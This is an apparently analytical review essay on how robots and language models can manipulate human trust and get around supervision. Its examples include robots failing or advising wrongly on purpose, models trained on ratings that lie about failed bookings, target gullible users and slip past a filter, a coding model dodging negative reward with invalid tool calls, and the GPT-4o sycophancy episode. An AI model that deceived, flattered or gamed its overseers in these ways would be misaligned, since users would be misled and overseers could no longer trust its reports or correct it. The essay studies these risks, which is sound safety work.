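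They then gave the robot the option of failing on purpose and made the bottles worth only 0.3 points each. The robot began with the can to test the person's trust. If the person stepped in, trust was already low enough. If the person let it continue, the robot deliberately failed with the bottles, and by the time it reached for the glass, the person had probably lost enough trust to intervene. A broken glass lowered the robot's utility whether or not anyone could have prevented it, so the robot gained from closer supervision.

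For comparison, Chen and colleagues simulated a robot that maximised trust itself. It also went for the glass first, but partly because the person would probably step in and so would not see it fail. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this robot averaged −1.65 points, while the one that maximised the team's score averaged −1.36. The difference is small, but both robots used the same model of the person, and the trust-maximising robot had a reason to keep the person from seeing its failures.

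No participant ever met a robot that failed on purpose. The same is true of *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021), which simulates a robot that lowers trust for a less benign reason. The robot and a person search 15 sites for threats. At each site, the robot goes in first, scans for danger and advises the person whether to wear heavy protective gear. The gear protects the person if there is a threat but wastes time if the site is safe.

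The robot's behaviour depends on how it expects a distrustful person to react. Under the "disuse" assumption, people who distrust the robot ignore its advice and use their own judgement, so it has no reason to mislead them. Under the "reverse psychology" assumption, they do the opposite of what it recommends. A thoroughly distrusted robot is then as useful as a trusted one, because it can recommend the wrong thing and get the right result. Only a person with a middling level of trust, who might either follow the advice or do the opposite, is hard to steer. Guo and colleagues assumed that a failure moves trust twice as much as a success, so bad advice was the quickest way to move trust away from that level. Each piece of bad advice also made the robot look wrong, which lowered trust further and made the next piece more effective.

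They tried to correct this by adding a bonus for gaining trust, which shrank as the mission went on. In one set of simulations that started with low trust, the bonus raised final trust from 0.22 to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, but worsened the team's average score from −768 to −833. When the mission started with high trust, the bonus barely lowered the score. Even with the bonus, the robot would still mislead a distrustful person at the last site, where future trust had no value.

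The bonus worked as well as it did because the robot in this model could gain trust only by giving correct advice. The invoice agent can gain trust by flattery, so the same bonus would reward flattery too.

Guo and colleagues warn that people may eventually stop using a robot that manipulates them, even if it helps with the task in the short run. The robot's theory of human behaviour can also be wrong. When the robot assumed people would do the opposite of what it said, but they ignored it and used their own judgement, the average score was −809, compared with −711 under the correct assumption.

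### The designers' case and their warning

All of these designers have a good reason to let robots influence trust. The team loses time and work when trust is too low. Some people in Chen and colleagues' study stopped an arm that could have handled the glass, and Zahedi and Sreedharan's players spent minutes watching a robot that was going to finish its errand. Neither study aimed to maximise trust. When trust is too high, as with the fragile glass, a robot that can reduce it prevents an accident.

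Other research aims at the same kind of control. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) fits models of a supervisor's trust to data from 51 participants. The researchers plan to let a robot use such models to steer trust towards what they call an appropriate level. About a third of the participants had what the paper calls pessimistic trust dynamics and 8 percent had optimistic ones, so the robot would have to steer different people differently. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) deals with robots that share space with people, for instance when two vehicles compete for a lane. Such a robot can keep its influence over people by being unpredictable, but they then trust it less. The BAIT planner balances influence against trust. In a user study, people trusted it more than robots that planned only for influence, and it avoided the loss of performance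 that came with planning only for trust.

Each of these designs needs a standard for how much trust is appropriate, and in practice that standard comes from the robot's own model of the task and its abilities. If the model is wrong, the robot will steer trust to the wrong level just as competently. For example, the rover's model might give its capacity as three samples when its store holds only one. The rover would then earn trust with slow, correct plans and use that trust to carry out fast plans that fail, mostly when nobody is watching.

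Zahedi and Sreedharan warn that the robot's model of the task may be wrong. They suggest having the planner assume a small chance that an unwatched task fails, with a heavy penalty and a rapid loss of trust if it does. With suitable values, the robot would stop short of winning complete trust, and its supervisor would still have a reason to monitor it. But a designer has to choose these values, and will find it hard to estimate how often the robot will fail without knowing where its model is wrong.

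### Earning trust or manipulating it

The control-incentive test cannot separate flattery from better work, because both act along the same path, through the clerk's trust. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, makes this point about people's power to override AI systems. An agent can make its overseers less likely to intervene either by earning their trust or by manipulating them. An incentive to reduce intervention is therefore not a danger sign in itself, and the danger depends on how the agent reduces it.

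One answer depends on what caused the trust. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi and Miller, 2020) calls trust warranted if it results from the system's trustworthiness. Suppose a user trusts a model because it has a polished interface. Good interfaces and good models often go together, since both come from large budgets, but this user's trust is unwarranted because it would stay the same if the model got worse. The paper proposes testing for warranted trust by measuring trust, changing how well the system performs, and measuring trust again. The more the trust changes, the more of it was warranted.

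A firm could try this on the invoice agent by quietly replacing the careful version, which makes errors in 2 percent of payments, with one that makes errors in 5 percent. A clerk who checks 30 percent of payments would then find about three errors in the next 200 payments instead of about one. Warranted trust should fall, though it might take a few hundred payments, while the flattered clerk's trust might hardly change.

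Trust can be calibrated without being warranted. A clerk who has fallen for flattery may happen to trust the agent exactly as much as it deserves, and *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) likewise notes that appropriate trust need not be warranted. This becomes a problem if the agent gets worse and the clerk's trust doesn't change.

Clark distinguishes trust from capture by asking what the agent could gain if its overseers saw its conduct accurately. An agent's conduct affects what overseers observe, which affects whether they intervene. The agent may also be able to change what they observe without changing its conduct. If it would gain from doing so, Clark calls the result capture. If the agent would lose nothing when the observations were forced to be truthful, it influences overseers only through its conduct, and the result is trust. If overseers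 saw the invoice agent's work accurately, it would gain nothing from flattery but would still benefit from doing better work. Clark adds that the test only classifies a channel of influence. Separate evidence is needed to establish whether the agent has such a channel and whether it gains from using it.

The robot that drops bottles on purpose fails this test, even though its aim is to protect the person's wine glass. The person ends up trusting the robot about the right amount with the glass, but because of false evidence about how well it handles bottles. The trick might not work if the person knew the robot had staged the failures. A robot that could talk might warn the person instead, but Chen and colleagues note that their arm had no way to do so. Asking for help is another honest signal. Estimates in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* suggest that a robot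 can raise trust by asking for help with hard tasks, which also gives the supervisor accurate information about where it may struggle.

Zahedi and Sreedharan's trust-aware robot is harder to classify because it fakes nothing and reaches its goals, yet gains by taking routes that its supervisor would stop if they saw them. It would therefore lose something if the supervisor had an accurate view of every plan. Jacovi and Miller argue that trust is always trust in a particular "contract", a specific thing that the system is supposed to do. The supervisor's trust is warranted if they trust the robot to fetch the coffee, but not if they trust it to take the route they expect. In the second case, the robot's good behaviour under observation has misled them. Explaining the efficient route would resolve the difference, though it would require some communication.

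Intent is one possible place to draw the line. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines it in a way that can be tested from behaviour. Roughly, an agent acts with the intention of causing an outcome if another action would have left it just as well off, had that action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome. If Alice would stop watering her plants once they were certain to grow anyway, then she waters them to make them grow. By this test, the invoice agent flatters the clerk with the intention of raising trust, because it would skip the flattery and save 0.1 units if trust were certain to reach 0.7 regardless.

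But the careful agent in the worked example passes the same test. It gives up 0.5 units to do better work and gains only trust in return, so it too would stop if the trust were guaranteed. Both agents intend to raise trust, but only one misleads the clerk. Knowing an agent's intent is more useful for predicting how long its good work would last. If the developers also penalised errors heavily enough, the agent would have a reason to keep working carefully even if trust were guaranteed.

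Carroll and colleagues treat intent as one of four aspects of manipulation. The others are incentives, harm and covertness, the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Covertness helps to distinguish manipulation from persuasion, since people usually know when someone is trying to persuade them. If an agent openly argues for fewer checks, the clerk can weigh the argument and reject it. Harm is a less reliable guide, because some apparent cases of manipulation benefit people, as the dropped bottles would, and people may still object to them.

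Clark's distinction requires overseers who can judge what they see, a limit that matters more as agents take on harder work. If overseers can't evaluate the agent's conduct, their decision not to intervene is never informed, so every drop in intervention counts as capture under the test, even if the agent has been honest. A clerk who can't read the contracts behind foreign invoices is in this position. Jacovi and Miller do allow for trust by proxy, in which an expert examines the system and others rely on the expert's opinion. The clerk could ask a colleague who reads the language to check some of those payments, provided that the agent can't influence which ones are checked.

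## Can training on user feedback teach this without any plan?

The robots that planned around trust did so because their designers had written a model of trust into their software. Language models usually learn their behaviour in training instead. In reinforcement learning, a model produces responses, each response receives a score, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. If the scores reflect people's approval, training favours whatever wins approval, even if the model has no representation of anyone's trust.

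Suppose the invoice agent compliments the clerk in 1 percent of its reports. The clerk gives a thumbs-up to 60 percent of the reports with a compliment and 50 percent of those without, although the payments are equally accurate. If the developers keep only the approved reports and train the agent to write more like them, the odds of a compliment grow by a factor of 1.2 each round. After 20 rounds, about 28 percent of reports would contain one, and after 30 rounds about 71 percent. These numbers are invented and real training is messier, but compliments can spread this way as long as the agent's reports vary, even if it never predicts that a compliment will please the clerk.

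Such an agent may not intend to raise trust under the test that Ward and colleagues propose for intent. If complimenting the clerk has become a habit, the agent would keep doing it even if the clerk's trust were guaranteed. The compliments would raise the clerk's ratings even without that intent.

### Hearts and farewells

Something very like this happened at Meta, whose chatbot lets users react to a message with a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training a reward model, a program that scores responses, to predict which messages would get a heart, and then using it to train a chat model. All three versions of the chat model were trained for helpfulness, with a weight of 0.7, and safety, with a weight of 0.3. The weight on hearts was zero in the first version, 0.1 in the second and 0.3 in the third.

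The company tested each of the three versions on at least a million prompts from real users. Hearts rose by 9.7 percent with the second version and 28 percent with the third. These increases are small in absolute terms because only about one message in a thousand got a heart to begin with. Helpfulness scores fell by about 4 and 16 percent, respectively.

The models also said goodbye more often with each version. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72 percent in the first version to 2.0 percent in the second and 2.8 percent in the third. Users often send a heart as they end a conversation, so messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have one. The training therefore rewarded farewells, and the models used them even where they made no sense. In one case, a model answered a user's greeting with a farewell. When another user typed gibberish several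 times in a row, the third version said goodbye every time.

This is good evidence of selection without a plan, because the habit was a poor way to please anyone. A model planning how to win users' affection would have little reason to say goodbye to someone who had just said hello.

### Simulated users and failed bookings

A year earlier, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had tested how far such training could go. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its responses from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model towards the first group and away from the second, collected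 new conversations, and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

They did this in four settings:

| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user wants to do something harmful, such as gamble or steal | Encourage it |
| Booking assistance | The booking tool returns an error that the user can't see | Report a successful booking, talk the user out of booking, or carry on as if there had been no error |
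| Action advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, which makes the user more likely to try it |
| Political questions | The user's question reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The booking assistant is the closest of the four to the invoice agent. Simulated users tended to give low ratings when the assistant admitted an error. They couldn't see what the tool had returned, so a false report of success earned a good rating, and the conversation ended before a user would have discovered that there was no ticket. A clerk who rates the invoice agent's reports before the suppliers have confirmed payment would reward the same kind of false report.

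Before this training, the model behaved almost entirely acceptably, apart from some of its action advice. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the method searched for it only by sampling the model's own responses at random. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, more than three times as many as the Llama model has, also became much more harmful.

### Finding the users who can be swayed

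In those experiments every simulated user gave gameable feedback, which a model can make more positive without improving what it is supposed to measure. This is unrealistic for therapy talk, since many people would rate a chatbot higher for telling them a hard truth. So Williams and colleagues divided these users into a gameable group and a non-gameable group. The model saw notes about each user's character, which described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and give the rest appropriate advice.

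The model might have relied on the meaning of the word "gullible" to choose its targets, so Williams and colleagues also tested an arbitrary cue. Half of the users were gameable, and the notes differed only in that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to exploit the users who liked red, and it learned this faster than it had with the gullible users. The researchers suggest that being told a user is gullible may make a model more careful at first. A model can therefore learn this kind of targeting from any visible feature that correlates with easy approval, without any insight into human weakness.

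In another version, users' opening messages did not show which group they belonged to, so the model had to tell the groups apart from the rest of the conversation. It did so imperfectly, behaving harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and 20 percent of conversations with the others.

In a firm with fifty clerks, 2 percent is one clerk. If that clerk approves any report that sounds confident, and the agent can tell which clerk it is writing to, training on ratings could produce an agent that misleads that clerk but is honest with the other forty-nine, so its average record would look fine.

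Williams and colleagues asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before it answered, which it had not done in training. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Sometimes it also wrote that it should mislead the user for the user's own benefit, or validate their beliefs so that they would come back. But the reasoning a model writes down may not be what produces its answer. The researchers also think training may have distorted the reasoning, so that the model found excuses for whatever had earned high ratings. Their experiments can't show whether training gave the model a plan.

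### Remedies that partly backfired

One obvious remedy is to continue safety training. The researchers mixed standard safety data into every round, at up to 75 percent of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy talk, but it improved the model's scores on public tests for toxic language and sycophancy (agreeing with, praising or validating a user beyond what the facts warrant). A developer who relied on those tests would have thought the remedy had worked.

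Even without this remedy, the tests were poor at detecting the harmful behaviour. Models that had learned to encourage theft or lie about bookings often scored about the same as the original model. When only 2 percent of users were gameable, the difference in scores disappeared. General tests contain few of the cues that trigger the behaviour.

The other remedy was to have a second model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation and filter out the harmful ones before training. The researchers tried several versions of this filter, which often helped, but none worked best everywhere. In booking assistance, the filter stopped the model being trained from learning to lie about bookings, but that model instead learned to discourage users from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter missed much of this, even though its input included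 the tool's error and its instructions listed hiding errors from the user as an example of deception. Training had selected for behaviour that pleased the user and got past the filter.

These results show that the behaviour can happen, but they don't measure how often it does. The booking tool always failed. In the action-advice setting, users who chose the harmful option went on to have a good experience, which Williams and colleagues call unrealistic. The models are also small and now old. The researchers expected longer conversations to give more scope for manipulation, but training on conversations of up to ten steps became unstable and did not make the behaviour worse.

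### What later work found

The biggest gap was the lack of real users. Williams and colleagues point to a study from the same year by Jiaxin Wen and others, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people judging their answers. Meta's hearts later provided a much milder example from a public product.

Meta has since become warier of these signals. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) report on fifteen versions of the models behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They tried to predict reactions such as the thumbs-up, but concluded that the predictions were unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. Users tended to give the thumbs-up to a concrete answer rather than to the clarifying question that preceded it, so the reward would have favoured long answers over useful questions. Users also gave it at the end of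 conversations, where flattery and good wishes are common. The predictor could also score well by recognising the type of conversation, because the proportion of positive reactions differed greatly between, for example, romantic role-play and image generation. The team now uses the predicted thumbs-up only as one of several scores for choosing training examples.

Their twelfth version shows how a signal can fail to track what it is supposed to measure. A reward model trained on user conversations scored that version's responses higher more than 70 percent of the time, but engagement fell when real users tried it. The team now treats any win rate above 65 percent as a warning. The rule is crude but useful, because a score that improves much faster than usual may mean that training has exploited a weakness in the score.

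Approval doesn't explain every such drift. When Nie and colleagues hid all emojis from the reward model, the average number per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chat model was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. A firm whose agent becomes friendlier therefore can't assume that the clerks' ratings caused the change.

The approval can also come from an automated judge. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines training in which such a judge scores responses against written criteria. If the criteria define supportiveness or courtesy as validating users, deferring to them or correcting them less, reinforcement learning can amplify this into measurable sycophancy. Replacing the clerk's thumbs-up with an AI judge would therefore not remove the problem if the judge's instructions favour pleasant reports.

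Predicting more than one user reaction might help. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) builds on the same idea as Meta's hearts but predicts several user behaviours over different periods. If hearts went up while return visits went down, for example, developers could see that something was wrong and penalise the behaviour responsible. This would work only for harms that affect what users do, because a user who never discovers that a report is false will behave like a satisfied one.

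### Training a coding model on live responses

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, continuously trains its coding model, Composer, on users' behaviour. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the process. The company collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' sessions with the current version and converts the users' responses into rewards. It then updates the model, runs tests to catch anything that has got worse, and releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours.

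Cursor reports that in an A/B test, which compares versions on separate groups of users, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent and waiting time by 10.3 percent. These gains are modest. A kept edit is better evidence than a thumbs-up, because the user has usually had a chance to run the code. It still doesn't verify that the code works, since people also keep code they haven't read.

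Composer also learned to avoid bad scores. To read a file or run a command, the model has to issue a correctly formatted request, called a tool call. Cursor originally threw out any training example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward. Selection is enough to explain this, although Cursor says the model did it "deliberately". On a hard task, training made valid attempts less likely each time they failed but didn't penalize invalid ones, so invalid ones became relatively more common. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

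In the other, subtler case, part of the reward depended on the quality of Composer's edits, and the model could not lose points for code it hadn't written. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor does want it to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward did not measure whether a question was worth asking, and the model could keep gaining by asking more. Without a change, it would have edited less and less. Cursor noticed the rate of edits falling and changed the reward to stabilise it. Meta's reward did not measure whether a question was worth asking either, but it was biased against clarifying questions, because users seldom gave them a thumbs-up.

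Jackson and colleagues argue that live training also makes cheating harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, but real users who are trying to get something done are "less forgiving", so each attempt to game the reward becomes, in effect, a bug report. This argument has some merit, because a programmer whose code doesn't run will complain, while the simulated customers with the failed bookings had no way to do so.

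But neither of Cursor's examples depended on fooling a user. The broken requests worked because the company discarded the data, however annoyed the user may have been, and the company's monitoring caught the excess questions. The argument also assumes that the reward captures what users want, which is the point in doubt. It is most convincing where mistakes surface quickly. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but an error in a foreign invoice might go unnoticed until the supplier complains months later. As agents take on longer tasks, Cursor expects feedback to become rarer but more informative, because users will judge finished work.

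### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of training on user feedback going wrong is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday the company had noticed a problem, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

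OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the update was meant to make the model's personality more intuitive and effective, but OpenAI had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and the responses became overly supportive and disingenuous. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. A few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account, adding that besides flattering people, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

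According to this second post, the update added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed the use of memory and included more recent data. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment and published no experiment that separated the causes, so the ratings probably contributed, but this has not been proven.

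OpenAI failed to catch the problem before release. Its automated tests generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the automated tests and A/B results than to the testers' impressions, and released the model. It later called this the wrong decision.

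OpenAI's A/B test results were weaker evidence than they looked, because the company had just trained the model partly on the kind of ratings the tests measure. The tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between responses, and how much they use the product. Ratings could be expected to rise whether the model had become more useful or only more agreeable, so OpenAI couldn't use them to tell which had happened. The expert testers were a more independent check, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval.

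OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which should help reduce flattery that people tire of but would do less to reduce errors they never find.

### Has anyone tested the whole loop?

In all of these cases a model learned, or probably learned, to get better feedback without doing better work, but none shows a model reducing its own supervision. The simulated users did not check less as their ratings rose, and Cursor has not described any rule that would make it monitor Composer less if users were happier. The GPT-4o launch is the closest case, because favourable ratings helped the model get through a review. But that was one company decision, and nobody has suggested that the model gained any reward from it.

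To test the whole loop, researchers would have to train a language model under a supervisor whose trust score determines how often it checks the model's work, and let those checks affect the model's reward. They would compare it with a model whose supervisor checks at a fixed rate. If the first model learned to flatter its supervisor more than the second did, the likely cause would be the link between trust and checking. We found no such experiment, but our search was limited and could have missed one.

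Several studies cover parts of the loop. In Chen's escape games, language models checked a reliable teammate less, but the teammate followed a script and could not learn to seek their trust. *Trust or Check?* (2026) models users who learn by trial and error when to check an AI system, but it is a theoretical study of users' strategies rather than an experiment with language models.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) comes closest. In its tests, an AI agent handles customer service for a company that would rather not pay what it owes, such as a refund. The researchers first confirm that the agent knows what the customer is entitled to. The customer is another language model with a trust score between 0 and 1. The higher the score, the less readily it checks the agent's claims against the written policy. The score carries over between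 cases, so an agent could in principle build up trust and exploit it later.

Across 18 models, the customer's starting trust made almost no difference to how often the agents lied. With a business incentive but no instruction to deceive, they lied in about a quarter of cases at every trust level. The rate varied widely by model. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 almost never lied, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied about half the time. Starting trust had a much larger effect on whether the lies succeeded. Among the 11 models that lied most, about 18 percent of lies succeeded when trust started low and 58 percent when it started high. Customers detected 72 percent of the lies at low trust and 32 percent at high trust.

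So less checking helped the agents that lied, as expected, since the researchers had programmed the customer to check less when it trusted more. The agents did not appear to lie more to trusting customers. The researchers also trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on rewards that included how the dialogues ended. Rewarding the outcome the company preferred did not clearly increase lying. But the researchers measured lies rather than attempts to win trust, and compliments did not raise the trust score. An undetected lie raised it by 0.01, telling a customer with a score of 0.5 about the remedy they were owed raised it by 0.06, and a detected lie lowered it by about 0.33.

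*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) examined the intentions of AI sellers in a simulated online market. The sellers had no instructions to cheat, but all of them planned to take advantage of the end of the game, when a bad reputation could no longer hurt them. About 63 percent also showed an intention to shed a bad record by re-entering under a new identity. These are signs of planning rather than habits selected by training, and a seller's reputation affects its sales, not how often a supervisor checks its work.

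Other researchers have proposed the missing rule but not tested it. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) studies agents that submit their reasoning to a validator, which audits some of it. As future work, it suggests lowering the chance of an audit towards zero as an agent builds a reputation for truthful reasoning. The paper argues that this would save effort and that the fear of losing its reputation would keep the agent honest. But that fear depends on audits that can catch a lie, and this rule would make audits rarest for the agents with the best reputations.

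## Does agreeing with users raise their trust?

Training on ratings can teach a model to compliment and agree with users, as it probably did in the GPT-4o update. But people can like a reply without trusting the agent that wrote it, and they may enjoy flattery while discounting it. Agreeing with the clerk can loosen the invoice agent's supervision only if it makes the clerk trust the agent more. Experiments with people have had mixed results, partly because "sycophancy" covers several behaviours.

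### Agreement, praise and validation

If a clerk thinks a duplicate invoice is genuine and the agent says so too, that is sycophantic agreement. If the agent compliments the clerk's sharp eye, that is praise, which can come with or without agreement. Validation affirms what people did or felt, and it can contradict what they say. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and gets the answer "You did what's right for you". *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) divides sycophancy differently, by whether the AI uncritically backs a user's factual claims, judgements or feelings.

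Agreement and praise also appear to be separate inside language models. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) gave models simple questions they could answer, such as 18 − 12, along with a user's right or wrong suggestion. They recorded the models' internal activity during responses that agreed with a wrong suggestion, agreed with a right one, or contained praise. For each behaviour, the difference between the average activity with and without it gave a direction in the model's internal space. In the early layers of one model, Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical. They were nearly unrelated by layer 25, then moved somewhat closer again in later layers. The direction for praise was distinct from both throughout.

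The researchers then added these directions to the model's activity while it answered. Adding the one for sycophantic agreement changed the rate of that behaviour by about 17 percentage points, averaged across layers, and changed the other behaviours by only about 1 point. The behaviours were less separate in a smaller Llama model, where steering praise changed the rate of praise by 39 points and that of another behaviour by 8. The study did not test validation, and its methods detect only linear patterns, so the behaviours may still share other mechanisms. But a developer can't assume that reducing one of them reduces the rest. An invoice agent trained to stop giving compliments could still call a duplicate invoice genuine.

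### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

The largest experiments on trust tested the effects of validation. Cheng and colleagues first found that 11 language models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. They then ran three experiments, published in *Science* in March 2026, with 2,405 participants in total.

In the first two experiments, with 804 and 801 participants, people imagined they had written a post on a Reddit forum where users ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong. Participants then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of live chat with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

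People rated the replies that took their side 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. An earlier preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), covered only the first and third experiments and reported a 9 percent rise in both. In those two experiments, trust in the AI's competence was 6 to 8 percent higher, trust in its integrity was 6 to 9 percent higher, and people were 13 percent more willing to use it again. The differences in trust are roughly half a point on a scale from 0 to 7.

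These effects are real but modest, and their cause is ambiguous. The other chatbot told people they had behaved badly, so the gap could come from people liking approval, disliking disapproval, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison. When they looked into neutral replies, they found people often read them as approval.

### A penalty for candour

An ordinary assistant is a more useful comparison because most people already use one. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model, GPT-5.4-mini, four personas. The baseline had no special instructions. They told the objective persona to put accuracy before agreement, remain respectful, and keep its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason to change it. They told the soft-sycophantic persona to be supportive and disagree only gently, and the hard-sycophantic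 persona to agree even if that meant getting the facts wrong.

| Persona | General knowledge: correct | Correct after pressure from a user | Accepts the user's framing | Sides with both parties to a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | 20.3% | 19.4% |
| Baseline | 54.3% | 59.6% | 50.5% | 24.6% |
| Soft-sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | 58.8% | 40.7% |
| Hard-sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | 71.6% | 62.7% |

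All four personas did about equally well on the general-knowledge questions, which included no user opinion. They differed when a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer. The last column comes from pairs of posts that describe the same conflict from opposite sides. In 63 percent of these pairs, the hard-sycophantic persona told both people they were not at fault.

Naveed and Fain then had 200 people each talk with one of the personas about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. On a five-point scale, average trust was 4.26 for the baseline and 3.73 for the objective persona. The adjusted difference was 0.52 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.78. People also found the objective persona less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others.

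Neither sycophantic persona earned significantly more trust than the baseline. The study mainly found that candour lowered trust. With only about 50 people per persona, it could have missed a small increase in trust from flattery. There may also have been little room for an increase, because the baseline already agreed with users' stated views 72 to 80 percent of the time on three tests where 50 percent would be neutral.

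The objective persona's lower ratings are enough to distort supervision. If a firm converted these ratings to a signal between 0 and 1 and set the monitoring rate to one minus the signal, as in the invoice example, it would check about 19 percent of the baseline's work and about 32 percent of the objective persona's. Yet the objective persona is much better at sticking to a correct answer.

These results don't show that people dislike accuracy, because the accuracy figures come from separate tests and the policy questions had no correct answers. The instructions changed the personas' tone as well as their willingness to disagree, so the objective persona may have lost trust because of its tone. If so, a more tactful agent could be equally candid and lose less trust.

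In a second study, 198 people each wrote two emails, about the wrong headphones and about noisy neighbours, and revised them with feedback from one persona. People with the objective persona added about 15 words to their drafts, compared with 7 for those with the soft-sycophantic persona, but the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly. Naveed and Fain report no trust ratings for this study. They would have been useful because reviewing someone's draft is closer to an agent's work than debating the four-day week.

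Agreeing with users does seem to raise their trust when the comparison is a strictly neutral AI. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants. The neutral AI offered several perspectives without taking sides and had the same instructions on tone as the sycophantic one. Over three weeks of conversations about personal problems, people felt better understood by the sycophantic AI, found it more helpful and reported stronger intentions to follow its advice. In another study, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI without labels, and 54.6 percent wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who preferred the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

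Feeling understood is not the same as trust, but intending to follow advice is close to relying on it. The two sets of results are compatible if ordinary assistants already agree with users enough to gain most of the trust that agreement can bring. In that case, the invoice agent would have little to gain from flattering the clerk more, and more to gain from not telling the clerk about a mistake.

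### Users who notice

A chatbot that agrees with users can also seem less authentic if it flatters them. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that was either complimentary or neutral in tone, and that either came round to their opinion or kept presenting both sides. The complimentary chatbot seemed less authentic when it agreed (3.55 on a seven-point scale) than when it presented both sides (4.03). The neutral chatbot seemed more authentic when it agreed (4.09) than when it presented both sides (3.71).

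Sun and Wang conclude that agreement combined with compliments lowers trust, while agreement in a neutral tone raises it. They infer this from a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, here authenticity. But agreement also made people less irritated and less inclined to look for flaws, compliments made the chatbot feel more like a social presence, and both were associated with higher trust on most measures. The net effect of flattery on trust is therefore unclear. The compliments were also less noticeable than intended, since people rated the complimentary chatbot only slightly friendlier than the neutral one (4.97 against 4.81).

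The first experiment by Cheng and colleagues offers some evidence that agreement builds trust better in a dry, professional tone than in a warm one. Half of the AI's replies had a warm, human-like style, and warmth and sycophancy together produced less trust in the AI's integrity than expected from their separate effects, though this result was only just statistically significant. If so, removing an agent's compliments could make its agreement more convincing. One man whose chatbot had agreed with him in a neutral tone thought it did so because he was "making good points".

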